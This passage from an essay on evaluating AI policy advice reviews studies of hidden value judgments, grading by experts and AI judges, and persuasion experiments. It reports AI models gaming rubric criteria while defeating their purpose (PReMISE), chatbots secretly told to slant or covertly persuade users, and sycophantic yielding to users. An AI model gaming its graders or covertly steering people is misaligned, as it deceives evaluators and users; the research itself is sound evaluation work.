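Except for pensions, the models' averages are within about 4 points of an equal split. The large share they gave housing may therefore come more from the seven housing items on the list than from any view about housing. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect topics in public debate. This is also possible, especially since the instructions mentioned housing shortages in both countries. A tester could separate these explanations by listing three housing items instead of seven and seeing whether housing's share falls.

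Even with a better comparison, actual budgets would not be a neutral standard. They reflect promises to past contributors, the political influence of older voters and many earlier compromises. Copying them exactly would mean endorsing those decisions. Someone who thinks governments neglect young people might prefer the models' budgets to the real ones. The researchers can show that the models depart from current policy, but not that the departure is a mistake. An official still needs to know about it, because anyone proposing a budget that halves the share for pensions should say so and give a reason.

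### Reading the same document differently

A model's summary can also reflect a value judgment about what deserves attention. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (May 2026), Carvão, Adler and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Claude and Grok a Biden administration rule on which countries could use the most powerful American AI systems. All three identified it as a national security document. When given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified the rule's cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control.

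The researchers had the models score many other policies for their emphasis on national security, safety, civil rights, antitrust and economic resilience. Grok's scores gave nearly two thirds of the policies a single dominant category. ChatGPT's and Claude's scores were more than twice as likely to show several goals in the same policy. An official who switched systems could therefore get a different account of the same bill from the same instructions.

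Finding more goals in a policy is not always better. Some policies have one main purpose, and an analyst who found some of every goal in every policy would be no help. The article does not give the models' versions, and it acknowledges that product design, hidden instructions and chance may all contribute to the differences. In the fuller paper, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their own checklist contains value judgments, because anyone who designs a framework has to choose what to measure and how to weigh it. They publish those choices so that readers can object to them.

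### Recovering hidden weights from medical advice

Medical triage allows a more precise test, because researchers can separate the probability a model assigns to an emergency from what it recommends. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reported such a test in July. The paper began with earlier results for ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. In 576 written cases, the service had recommended an emergency department for only 48 percent of the emergencies and for about 10 percent of the other patients.

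The researchers asked several models for the probability of an emergency in one conversation and for a recommendation in another. They then found the probability at which each model began to send patients to the emergency department. If a model wants to minimize expected cost, that threshold is

threshold = cost of an unnecessary referral / (cost of an unnecessary referral + cost of a missed emergency)

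This is the same calculation as for Rudner's drug. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a model should refer patients once the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. Conversely, a model that starts referring patients at 20 percent is acting as if a missed emergency were four times as bad as an unnecessary referral. A tester could use the same method to infer how a model weighs the two kinds of error in advice on school closure.

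The implied weights varied between models and, within a single model, with the amount of reasoning. An official who switched models or changed the amount of reasoning could change the values behind the advice without realizing it. When the researchers stated the weights in plain language, most models adjusted. GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50 percent more emergencies when they told it that missing one was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. GPT-5.4 followed the stated weights closely. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction, but by less than the instructions required.

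Unstated weights probably explain only part of the problem with ChatGPT Health. If a model only becomes more willing to refer patients, unnecessary referrals should usually rise along with the emergencies it catches. Unnecessary referrals did not rise with GPT-5-mini, so stating the weights may also have made its decisions more consistent. Yamin and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because the original version was no longer available.

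The recovered weights also depend on the probabilities a model states, and most of these models were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model refers patients whose true risk is above 10 percent, but states a 10 percent risk as 30 percent. Its referrals imply that a missed case is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary referral if testers use the true probabilities, but only about 2.3 times as bad if they use the stated ones. Testers can therefore mistake a bad estimate for a hidden value judgment, so they should check calibration first.

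### Teaching models to apply stated values

Telling a model which values to use doesn't help if it can't apply them. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October on six small models of the kind an office might run on its own computers. In one case, a college must decide whether to offer a struggling student extra support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above 9 percent.

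When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. Their probabilities also shifted when the researchers added the costs, although the evidence about the student hadn't changed. Costs should affect what an adviser recommends, but not how likely the adviser thinks the event is. A minister who stressed how terrible an outbreak in schools would be might get a higher estimate of transmission from such a model and mistake it for new evidence.

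The researchers trained the models on examples in which the decision followed from the model's own probability. This greatly reduced the contradictions. The improvement carried over to new subjects, but less well to new ways of describing the costs. When answering directly, the trained models still got 16 to 43 percent of their decisions wrong if the costs came in an unfamiliar format.

In another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text. When they answered directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, or that none were, in 11 to 43 percent of cases. After training, they did so in 85 to almost 100 percent. An adviser with this skill could tell a minister, "You haven't said how bad an unnecessary closure would be, and the answer depends on it." But this training teaches a model only to apply whatever costs it receives, including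 unreasonable ones. It also covers only choices between two actions with two known costs, whereas a minister may not be able to put a number on a month of lost schooling.

### What a good flag contains

To flag a value judgment well, an adviser has to name the value at stake, show where it enters the advice, and explain how the recommendation would change under another weighting. Advisers often write only that "this decision involves difficult trade-offs between health and education". This is true, but a minister can't use it without knowing which trade-off the adviser made and whether it affected the recommendation.

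The earlier table of costs for closing schools can supply an example. Suppose lost schooling accounts for 30 of the cost of closing all schools and 15 of the cost of closing them for older pupils only. The rest is harm from illness. With a 0.7 chance that schools drive the spread, the expected costs are:

| Weight on lost schooling | Close all schools | Older pupils only | Keep them open | Best option |
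|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original table | 40 | 46 | 66 | Close all schools |
| Twice as much | 70 | 61 | 66 | Older pupils only |
| Three times as much | 100 | 76 | 66 | Keep them open |

An adviser could then write: "I recommend closing all schools. This depends on how I weighed lost schooling against illness, which is your decision and not a scientific finding. If you think lost schooling matters at least one and a half times as much as I assumed, I would recommend closing them for older pupils only. If you think it matters two and a half times as much, I would recommend keeping them open." The advice changes at 1.4 and about 2.3 times the assumed weight, but rounded figures are enough for a minister.

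The value judgment may enter somewhere other than the weights. An adviser may have used one meaning of "protect children", demanded strong evidence before accepting that children spread the virus, or left an option off the list. Each of these choices would need a different flag. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, recommends stating social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and preparing several policy packages that serve different goals. For the ozone limit, one package might prioritize the most sensitive children and another might prioritize lower costs. The adviser would give the recommended limit and expected deaths for each.

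No adviser can flag every choice, since even labelling a slide can involve a value judgment. A practical rule is to flag the choices that would change the recommendation if a reasonable person made them differently. Someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable, and graders make hidden trade-offs of their own.

When an adviser flags a value judgment, a tester can check the flag, like any other stated reason, by making the change it describes and asking again. Suppose the adviser says that doubling the weight on schooling would change its recommendation. If the tester doubles the weight and the recommendation stays the same, the flag did not describe how the adviser reached that recommendation. A well-written flag that fails this test is worse than no flag, because the minister will think the adviser has disclosed its value judgments.

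### Disclosing, abstaining or following the user

On policy questions, Claude and Muse did something close to declining to make recommendations, which is one way an adviser could try to avoid imposing values. But an adviser can steer a minister without recommending anything, by choosing which arguments to present. Across all subjects, 54 percent of Claude's hypothetical replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly, the highest rate of any model. Declining to recommend also leaves the minister to combine the probabilities and costs alone, the step where an adviser may be most useful.

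Following the user is more defensible than the word "sycophancy" suggests. If a minister has authority to decide how much schooling to sacrifice for older people's safety, the adviser should use the minister's weighting. But the minister's wishes have no bearing on how much children transmit the virus. The users in Pradhan and colleagues' study said only which side they leaned towards and gave no reasons. A model that changed its advice in response was therefore following what the user wanted to hear, without any information about which outcomes the user cared about.

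Disclosure does the most to preserve the minister's choice when it comes with a recommendation and an alternative weighting, but it does not remove the adviser's influence. Pradhan and colleagues cite a study in which warning people that a model was sycophantic did not reliably reduce the model's effect on them. A minister in a hurry may also read only the recommendation. So for a choice that depends mostly on values, an adviser could ask the minister for a weighting before recommending anything, or present two recommendations side by side if there is no time to ask.

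To test whether a model separates the minister's values from the minister's hopes, a tester can write three versions of the school brief, all with a 0.7 chance that schools drive the spread. The first uses the original weights. In the second, the minister adds, "I'm hoping to keep the schools open." In the third, the minister instead asks the adviser to count lost schooling three times as heavily. The adviser should recommend closing all schools in the first two versions and keeping them open in the third, and should give the probability as 0.7 every time.

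## Grading by experts and by AI judges

A program can check whether an adviser kept a probability at 0.7, but it takes a reader to judge whether a whole memo on school closure is well reasoned. Evaluators have used experts as readers and, increasingly, language models, which are faster and cheaper. There is no answer key, so evaluators can't count a reader's mistakes and usually check instead whether several readers give similar grades.

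### Three ways of grading

A grader who uses a rubric scores each memo separately against a list of criteria and usually adds up the scores. Totals from different graders are comparable only if the graders interpret the criteria the same way and are about equally strict. Adding scores also assumes that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. A memo that gets 3 points for clear writing and 0 for recognizing unknowns ties with one that gets 0 for writing and 3 for recognizing unknowns, though the first could do a minister much more harm.

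In a pairwise comparison, the grader reads two memos and picks the better one. A harsh grader and a lenient one can agree on the choice because neither has to decide what score a memo deserves. The AI judge in HypoArena gave almost every answer at least 4 out of 5, but it could still rank the models fairly consistently by comparing answers in pairs. However, the grader has to combine everything into one verdict, usually without explaining how, and the better memo may still be poor.

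In an oral examination, graders can ask follow-up questions to find out whether the adviser understands a phrase or is only repeating it, and whether a new fact changes the advice. But every candidate takes a slightly different test, so comparing their grades assumes that the examiners pressed everyone equally hard and did not let a pleasant voice affect their marks for reasoning.

### How far trained graders agree

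The American intelligence agencies have an official rubric for the standards in Directive 203, with detailed descriptions of poor, fair, good and excellent work. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different people using this rubric give the same report the same mark. The 15 raters had postgraduate training in the arts and humanities, and all had marked essays before. They spent two hours practising on sample reports and settling differences over what the criteria meant. Each rater then marked the same 64 reports alone over four days.

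The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the reports. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. By convention, a value below 0.40 is poor, one from 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and anything higher is excellent. Single raters had poor reliability, even after the training. The average of three raters had good reliability, which rose to excellent without the criterion on visual information. The average of all 15 was almost perfectly reliable.

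Pooling helps because one rater's harsh mark tends to cancel another's lenient one. If a single rater's marks have reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters' marks has a reliability of

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* at 0.35, for example, averaging three raters' scores gives 0.62 and averaging fifteen gives 0.89. The formula assumes that raters make independent errors, since averaging can't remove a mistake they all share.

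Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters, and real policy advice may need more. The problems behind their 64 reports came with all the information needed to solve them, so the raters never had to notice that a decisive fact was unavailable to anyone, not just left out of the report. The researchers also concluded in *Better Together* that the criteria were ambiguous and might seem to emphasize "process" over "deep quality". Specialists might agree more than these raters did because they know the subject, or less because they hold stronger opinions about it.

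### Four models at the Army War College

Senior military officers studying at the US Army War College take an oral examination after their core courses. Faculty members choose three questions from a list of 12 that the students have seen. The student answers each one for about five minutes and then faces ten minutes of follow-up questions. The examiners grade how well the student integrates ideas from different courses, thinks strategically and communicates. To pass, a student needs at least a B in all three skills.

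For *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) gave this examination by voice to four AI models in February and March 2026. Three panels, with eight examiners in total, asked each model two or three of the official questions, on subjects such as military culture and a strategy for the Western Hemisphere, and then improvised others. The models had no course materials.

| Model | Average grade (maximum 4.33) | Letter | Number of category grades |
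|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | A | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 15 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | B+ | 13 |

All four passed based on their combined grades, which ranged from B to A. ChatGPT's lowest grade in a single category was a B-minus, which counts as unsatisfactory under the rubric. Six of the eight examiners rated the AI systems overall as average or better compared with graduating students.

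The examiners' comments describe differences that don't show in the letter grades. Claude usually began by setting out who was involved and what constrained them, and then worked through the problem. ChatGPT's answers were mostly correct but thin. It cited an outdated procurement process as current and invented a reference to a curriculum it had never seen. Gemini answered its first question well, but each later answer was worse. One examiner would have given it high marks for the first answer alone. Grok began strongly but slipped into fragments and jargon, and some examiners found its tone arrogant.

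All four models also gave way when challenged in follow-up questions. When an examiner pointed out a planning error, Claude replied, "Of course. You're right." Boyce and colleagues treat this as a weakness and contrast the models with students who defend their positions. But an adviser who has made an error should admit it. To find out whether a model yields too easily, examiners would have to raise some objections they know to be wrong and see whether the model resists them.

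### How much weight the grades can bear

The examiners knew they were grading AI. Before the examination they had predicted grades between B-plus and A-minus, close to those they gave. They may have predicted well, or their expectations may have influenced their grading. One examiner gave the models grades in the A range and, in a survey afterwards, predicted grades from below average to failing.

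When asked about the key thinkers behind American counterinsurgency strategy in Iraq, Claude mentioned John Nagl, who was on the panel and is one of the study's three authors. Claude had no access to this information, and the mention may not have affected its grade, but having someone else read an anonymous transcript would have removed the doubt.

Length may explain part of Claude's lead. Students are supposed to speak for about five minutes. With one panel, Claude's first answers lasted nine or ten minutes, while the other models typically stopped after 30 to 60 seconds. One examiner gave Claude an A-plus in every category for being so comprehensive and organized. Another would have preferred that it state an opinion and defend it, and a minister with only two minutes might agree. Audio quality may also have affected the grades, since Gemini's voice became garbled after 10 to 15 minutes.

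Boyce and colleagues report that a lead as large as Claude's would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. That calculation treats every category grade as independent evidence, but an examiner who liked an answer probably marked it up in all three categories, and the members of a panel all heard the same performance. Counting each panel as a single result is more cautious. If the four models were equally good and each panel ranked them at random, the probability that one model would come top in all three panels would be 4 × (1/4)³, or 1 in 16. Claude probably performed best in this setting, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

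Boyce and colleagues draw modest conclusions about strategy. They write that the examination tests whether a candidate has an adequate grasp of strategic frameworks and does not test independent decisions with serious consequences. The rubric covers whether the candidate considers other viewpoints, but not whether the candidate identifies missing facts. All four models now have successors.

### Grading against an official document

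Evaluators can rely less on graders' opinions by comparing a model's answer with a document that experts have already written. How much they learn from the comparison depends on the document's purpose.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests how carefully AI systems read published policy reports. The RAND researchers wrote claims about the reports and asked the systems to sort them into six categories of truthfulness. The categories separate problems that a true-or-false test would lump together, such as claims that are partly inaccurate and claims that the report doesn't support.

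Results reported in April 2026 showed that the systems put between 48 and 54 percent of claims in the correct category. Guessing at random among the six categories would give about 17 percent, so the systems had learned something from the reports, but they still misjudged about half the claims. RAND's summary names no models and gives no human score, so an official can't tell how a current chatbot or a junior analyst would compare. The skill matters because an adviser who can't tell what a study of school outbreaks found from what somebody inferred from it will give the minister a false picture of the evidence. But these questions have right answers, so the test measures a skill that good judgment needs rather than judgment itself.

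In Romania, a proposed law comes with a memorandum that explains the reasons for it. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models the contents of 15 proposals and asked for the most likely official rationale. Each model answered five times per proposal. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how closely they matched the real memorandum.

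Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-chat and GPT-5-mini all averaged about 4.6. Three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.00. The models did well on laws that follow a standard pattern, such as those that put a European Union directive into effect. They invented plausible reasons for proposals that arose from particular political circumstances. Claude Haiku often found the right kind of argument but supported it with wrong article numbers or dates. Each model's 75 scores come from only 15 laws, so a different set of laws could change the averages.

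Even a perfect match would be weak evidence of good judgment. The memorandum is written by people who want the law to pass and have no duty to set out the best case against it. Suppose a government closes the schools and explains that this will protect children. A model that repeated this explanation would score close to 5. A model that pointed out that nobody knows how much children transmit the virus, and that pupils would lose a month of lessons, would score lower because the official text mentions neither. The same method would reward a model for reproducing the official case for a terrible law. Lucau and Voicu's scores show whether a model knows enough about a country's politics to guess its government's arguments, which is useful to an opposition researcher or a new member of staff.

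An expert's document is a better standard when the task is to pass on what the expert knows. In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) collected 85 scientific papers for which the scientists had also published a short brief for policymakers, and asked 13 models to write briefs from the papers. In examples that experts reviewed, models left out essential findings, invented numbers, and made vague recommendations with little evidence. Standard measures of textual similarity failed to capture the quality of a brief, so the researchers designed an AI judge to match expert opinion more closely.

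The Romanian results show the same problem with similarity scores. GPT-5-chat and GPT-5-mini tied on the AI judge's overall score, but on a common measure of textual similarity, one scored highest of the six models and the other lowest. Two sentences with opposite meanings can share nearly all their words, such as "Children spread the virus" and "Children do not spread the virus."

### Experts who barely agree

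Researchers face a similar grading problem when they choose projects, because nobody yet knows which will succeed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models choose as experienced people do. Ten AI safety researchers used a 1-to-5 scale to score 135 project proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

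At first the researchers agreed barely more often than chance. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair shared that preference 53 percent of the time before the discussions and 49 percent afterward. Agreement reached 68 percent only for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues therefore built their benchmark from confident judgments that scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that experts agree 77 percent of the time.

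The 77 percent figure applies to cases that at least one expert found clear. An evaluator of policy advice could build a benchmark in the same way, by dropping every pair of memos that divided the experts, but this may exclude the cases in which a minister most needs good advice.

In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 matched the experts' preferences in 60 percent of the pairs, and every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 19 out of 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

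Baig and colleagues found two biases that lowered the models' scores. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability that one was better by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable matched the experts on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60 percent come from the same runs, Fable matched them on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. This is discouraging, because two memos for a minister would usually answer the same question. But a minister does want the question answered, so the second bias might do less damage there.

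Matching these ten experts' judgments is also a limited goal. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or about six minutes per proposal, before the discussions began. A reader of the *TASTE* post objected that neither the experts nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. And since nobody carried out the projects, the experts may have been wrong about some of them.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with papers that human researchers later published. Expert reviewers judged both without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A grader who gives one overall mark could easily overrate a weaker idea because it is well presented, so an evaluator should ask for separate marks for presentation and expected success.

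### When the rubric leaves the winner open

Graders can agree on every fact about two memos and still have no basis for choosing between them. For example, a ministry might draw up four criteria, and a grader might check two memos on school closure against them.

| Criterion (1 = met, 0 = not met) | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the missing fact on which the choice depends | 1 | 0 |
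| States the trade-off between illness and lost schooling | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends one course of action | 0 | 1 |
| Fits on one page | 0 | 1 |

The ministry has not fixed the weights, but it has said that the two criteria favouring memo A may together carry between 30 and 70 percent of the total. If their share is *w*, memo A scores *w* and memo B scores 1 − *w*, so memo A's lead is 2*w* − 1. That lead ranges from −0.4 at 30 percent, where memo B wins, to +0.4 at 70 percent, where memo A wins. The grader therefore can't derive a winner from the rubric.

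Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, turn this into a general test. For each criterion, they subtract memo B's score from memo A's and multiply the difference by the criterion's weight, then add up the results. They find the smallest and largest totals that the permitted weightings can produce. Memo A wins only if the smallest total is above zero, and memo B only if the largest is below zero. In all other cases, a judge who picks a winner has added a value judgment. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the judge doesn't disclose it. It is the same fault as an undisclosed value judgment in the advice, but committed by the grader.

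The minister can settle the matter by openly deciding how to weight the criteria. If the two criteria favouring memo A carry at least 60 percent of the weight, the gap is between +0.2 and +0.4 and memo A wins. Anyone who disagrees with the result then knows to dispute the minister's weighting.

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, released in November 2026, to test whether AI judges respect this limit. Its tasks are simple, such as adding or comparing numbers, so a program can check whether each response is correct, complete, properly formatted and short, and whether it includes a required word. In the main experiment, the judges received the exact result for each criterion, so they didn't have to read the responses. The rules let them pick a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on something, they had to answer that the result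 was undetermined. The rules explicitly banned counting which response had won more criteria.

Six open models, running without step-by-step reasoning, were right every time one response was better or the two were equal. But when the criteria conflicted, they sometimes picked a winner anyway, from 9 percent of the 1,345 cases for Mistral-Small-24B to 81 percent for GLM-4-9B. Many of these choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses. In all 577 choices that stayed the same after the swap, the model had picked the response that won more criteria, which the rule forbade.

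Reasoning nearly eliminated this fault. Three open models that worked through the problem before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. The harder problems returned when judges had to read the responses themselves. Given the text and a rubric with no rule for trade-offs, GPT-6.1 Sol picked a winner without stating the extra assumption in 29.8 percent of 400 conflicts. Even a judge that follows the rule perfectly can go wrong if it misses a conflict that people see. Pan and colleagues also used real AI responses that four people had scored, choosing cases in which all four agreed that the criteria conflicted. Even with the strict rule, GPT-6.1 Sol declared a winner in 16 of 45 such cases, and one open model did so in 25 of 29.

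People also disagree about how well a response meets each criterion. When Pan and colleagues applied the strict rule to each human rater's own scores, the result contradicted that rater's overall preference only 0.6 percent of the time. When they replaced the rater's scores with the average of the other raters' scores for the same responses, the rate rose to 28.8 percent. Most of the disagreement therefore came from how people scored each criterion rather than how they weighed the criteria. A ministry that published its weights would still need to check whether its graders agree on, for example, whether a memo "states the trade-off".

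Declared weights also have a smaller drawback. In another set of human ratings, adding partial rules about trade-offs let the researchers decide an extra 2.5 percent of the comparisons. People disagreed with 3.9 percent of these new verdicts, compared with 0.9 percent of the verdicts in which the winner was at least as good on every criterion. The rate is still low, but an evaluator should report the two kinds of verdict separately.

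### Writing criteria that are hard to game

A developer who knows the rubric can train a model to satisfy its wording. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily this works. One AI model wrote responses designed to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose, and an AI judge scored them. Another model, which saw neither the strategy nor the score, decided whether each response was a cheat. On average, 46.4 percent of the attempts earned a high score and were judged to be cheats.

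The researchers then rewrote the criteria by adding limits on the maximum score, splitting vague criteria into smaller ones, and listing things that should earn no credit. This cut the success rate of the cheats to 36.0 percent. Agreement between judges barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Judges who agree with one another may be equally easy to fool, so an evaluator has to test for this separately.

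For the school memo, a model can meet a criterion such as "acknowledges uncertainty" with a stock sentence about the need for further research. A better criterion would be "Identifies a specific missing fact and says which finding would change the recommendation. General statements about uncertainty get no credit." A model could still invent a missing fact to meet this criterion, so the grader also needs some briefs with no missing facts.

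### What a defensible grading scheme needs

Graders should not know whether a person or a model wrote a memo, or which model. An evaluator can put all the memos in the same format, set a word limit so that length doesn't reveal the writer, and mix in some memos written by civil servants. For an oral examination, one person can ask the questions while others grade an anonymous transcript, which Boyce and colleagues suggest for future rounds. Graders should also finish before anyone knows how the policy turned out, since people rate the same decision more harshly after a bad result. An AI judge should see each pair of memos in both orders.

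Three graders are a sensible minimum for each memo, and they should grade independently before discussing it. Adding AI judges helps less than adding people if the models share blind spots, as Lucau and Voicu warn they may. If half of the variance in each AI judge's errors comes from biases common to all of them, averaging three judges leaves two thirds of the variance, and averaging a hundred still leaves about half. An evaluator can use AI judges to sort thousands of answers, but should have people grade a random sample of them.

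The panel should include people who disagree about the policy. If every grader wants the schools closed, a weak case for closure may score well unchallenged. The evaluator can measure this bias by writing two equally careful memos from the same facts, one for closure and one against, and comparing each grader's marks. A panel split equally between the two sides doesn't guarantee a fair average. If supporters of closure mark the memo for it 1.5 points higher than the other, and opponents mark it only 0.5 points lower, such a panel will still favour closure by half a point on average.

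The evaluator should publish the individual marks along with the average. Suppose the epidemiologists give a memo 9 out of 10 and the head teachers give it 5, while another memo gets 7 from everyone. Both average 7, but a minister should know what the head teachers think the first memo missed. Before grading starts, the evaluator should also publish the weights that may be given to each group's marks and state that "no winner" is an acceptable result.

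None of this ensures that the graders are measuring judgment. To check, an evaluator can take a memo that the panel praised, delete the paragraph admitting that nobody knows how much children transmit the virus, edit the surrounding text so the gap doesn't show, and give the memo to new graders. Their marks for recognizing unknowns should be much lower than the panel's, while their marks for clear writing should be about the same. If neither mark changes, the graders have been rewarding something other than judgment, even if they agree with each other.

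## Evidence from officials who use AI advice

A minister who receives an excellent memo on school closures may still skip the paragraph about missing evidence, or act on the one sentence that is wrong. To find out whether advice improves decisions, researchers have to compare what people decide with and without it. They have run most of these experiments on members of the public, who are much easier to recruit than ministers or civil servants.

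### A slanted adviser and a city budget

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 members of the American public, all Democrats or Republicans, to imagine they were running a city. Each divided some leftover money among four services, discussed the split with a chatbot, and could then change it. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, and the researchers had secretly told it to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

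| Average change in share of the budget, in percentage points | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved about 8 percent of the money towards the other party's priorities after conversations that averaged five exchanges. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but talked about different topics, such as the safety of citizens or a more equal society. Fact-checking would not catch this kind of slant, because every point can be true.

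About 54 percent of the people who talked to a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, and it seemed to influence them as much as it influenced those who didn't notice. But the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a moderate difference, and the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed. A real mayor would also have a finance department and political opponents to argue with before the money was spent.

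### Open and covert persuasion

Newer models can be more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 members of the public. On British policy questions, elite debaters, including four world champions, raised people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

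The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up.

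An official might therefore find a long memo full of facts more convincing than a short one with a better argument, which is a reason to set a page limit. Knowing the subject helps a little, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a minister may sign an order on the day of the conversation, before the effect fades.

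Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 registered American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

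The effect was small partly because 40 percent of the people with a slanted chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, but that can't be the whole explanation. Covert persuasion shifted the researchers' broader measure of attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. If all of that came from the other 60 percent, the effect on them was about 0.06, still far below the 0.36 from an open conversation.

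An official who asks about basic income has already raised the subject, so a smaller experiment in the same study may be more relevant. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a balanced account or a more favourable one. The favourable version shifted views by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.10 three weeks later. These chatbots had instructions to persuade, unlike the models in which Pradhan and colleagues found undisclosed positions, so an ordinary chatbot could have less influence.

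### Better forecasts from a bad adviser

Advice can improve a decision, and forecasts make the improvement easy to measure. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 members of the public to forecast six quantities, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). One group could consult OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

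Average errors were 24 percent smaller than the control group's for people with the good adviser and 28 percent smaller for people with the deliberately bad one. The bad adviser's larger reduction depends on one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without that question, the reductions were 41 percent for the good adviser and 29 percent for the bad one, though the researchers made this calculation only after seeing the data.

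Even a bad adviser may help people who know little about a subject, by giving them a number of roughly the right size. An official who already has a sound estimate gains less from such advice and can be harmed more by it. The experiment also doesn't show how people would have done without AI, since everyone had a chatbot.

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, so an official's corrections could make a forecast worse. *Putting a human in the loop* reports an experiment in which people could use a recommendation from an algorithm or from another person. More people chose the algorithm when they were free to adjust its recommendation. They also felt more confident, but the adjustments made the results less accurate.

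Governments often require a human check on AI. This finding gives reason to doubt what such checks achieve on factual questions, but it doesn't apply to questions of values. A minister might reject a recommendation to close schools because it gives too little weight to lost lessons. That is a judgment about values rather than a forecasting error, and an experiment that measures only accuracy can't show whether the minister was right to make it.

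### Do readers use a warning about the adviser?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) came closer to testing security officials by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants looked at the wings and tail of an aircraft and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

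On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These figures understate the risk of following wrong advice because the AI system was right in many of the trials overall. For trials in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model and estimated rates of about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the public.

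Training may explain the difference, but the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of practice answers right, while the public got 52 percent, which is close to guessing. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but cadets who were surer of themselves would also switch answers less often.

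The researchers also described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials with an extensively tested adviser and 4.6 percent with one still in testing. For the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

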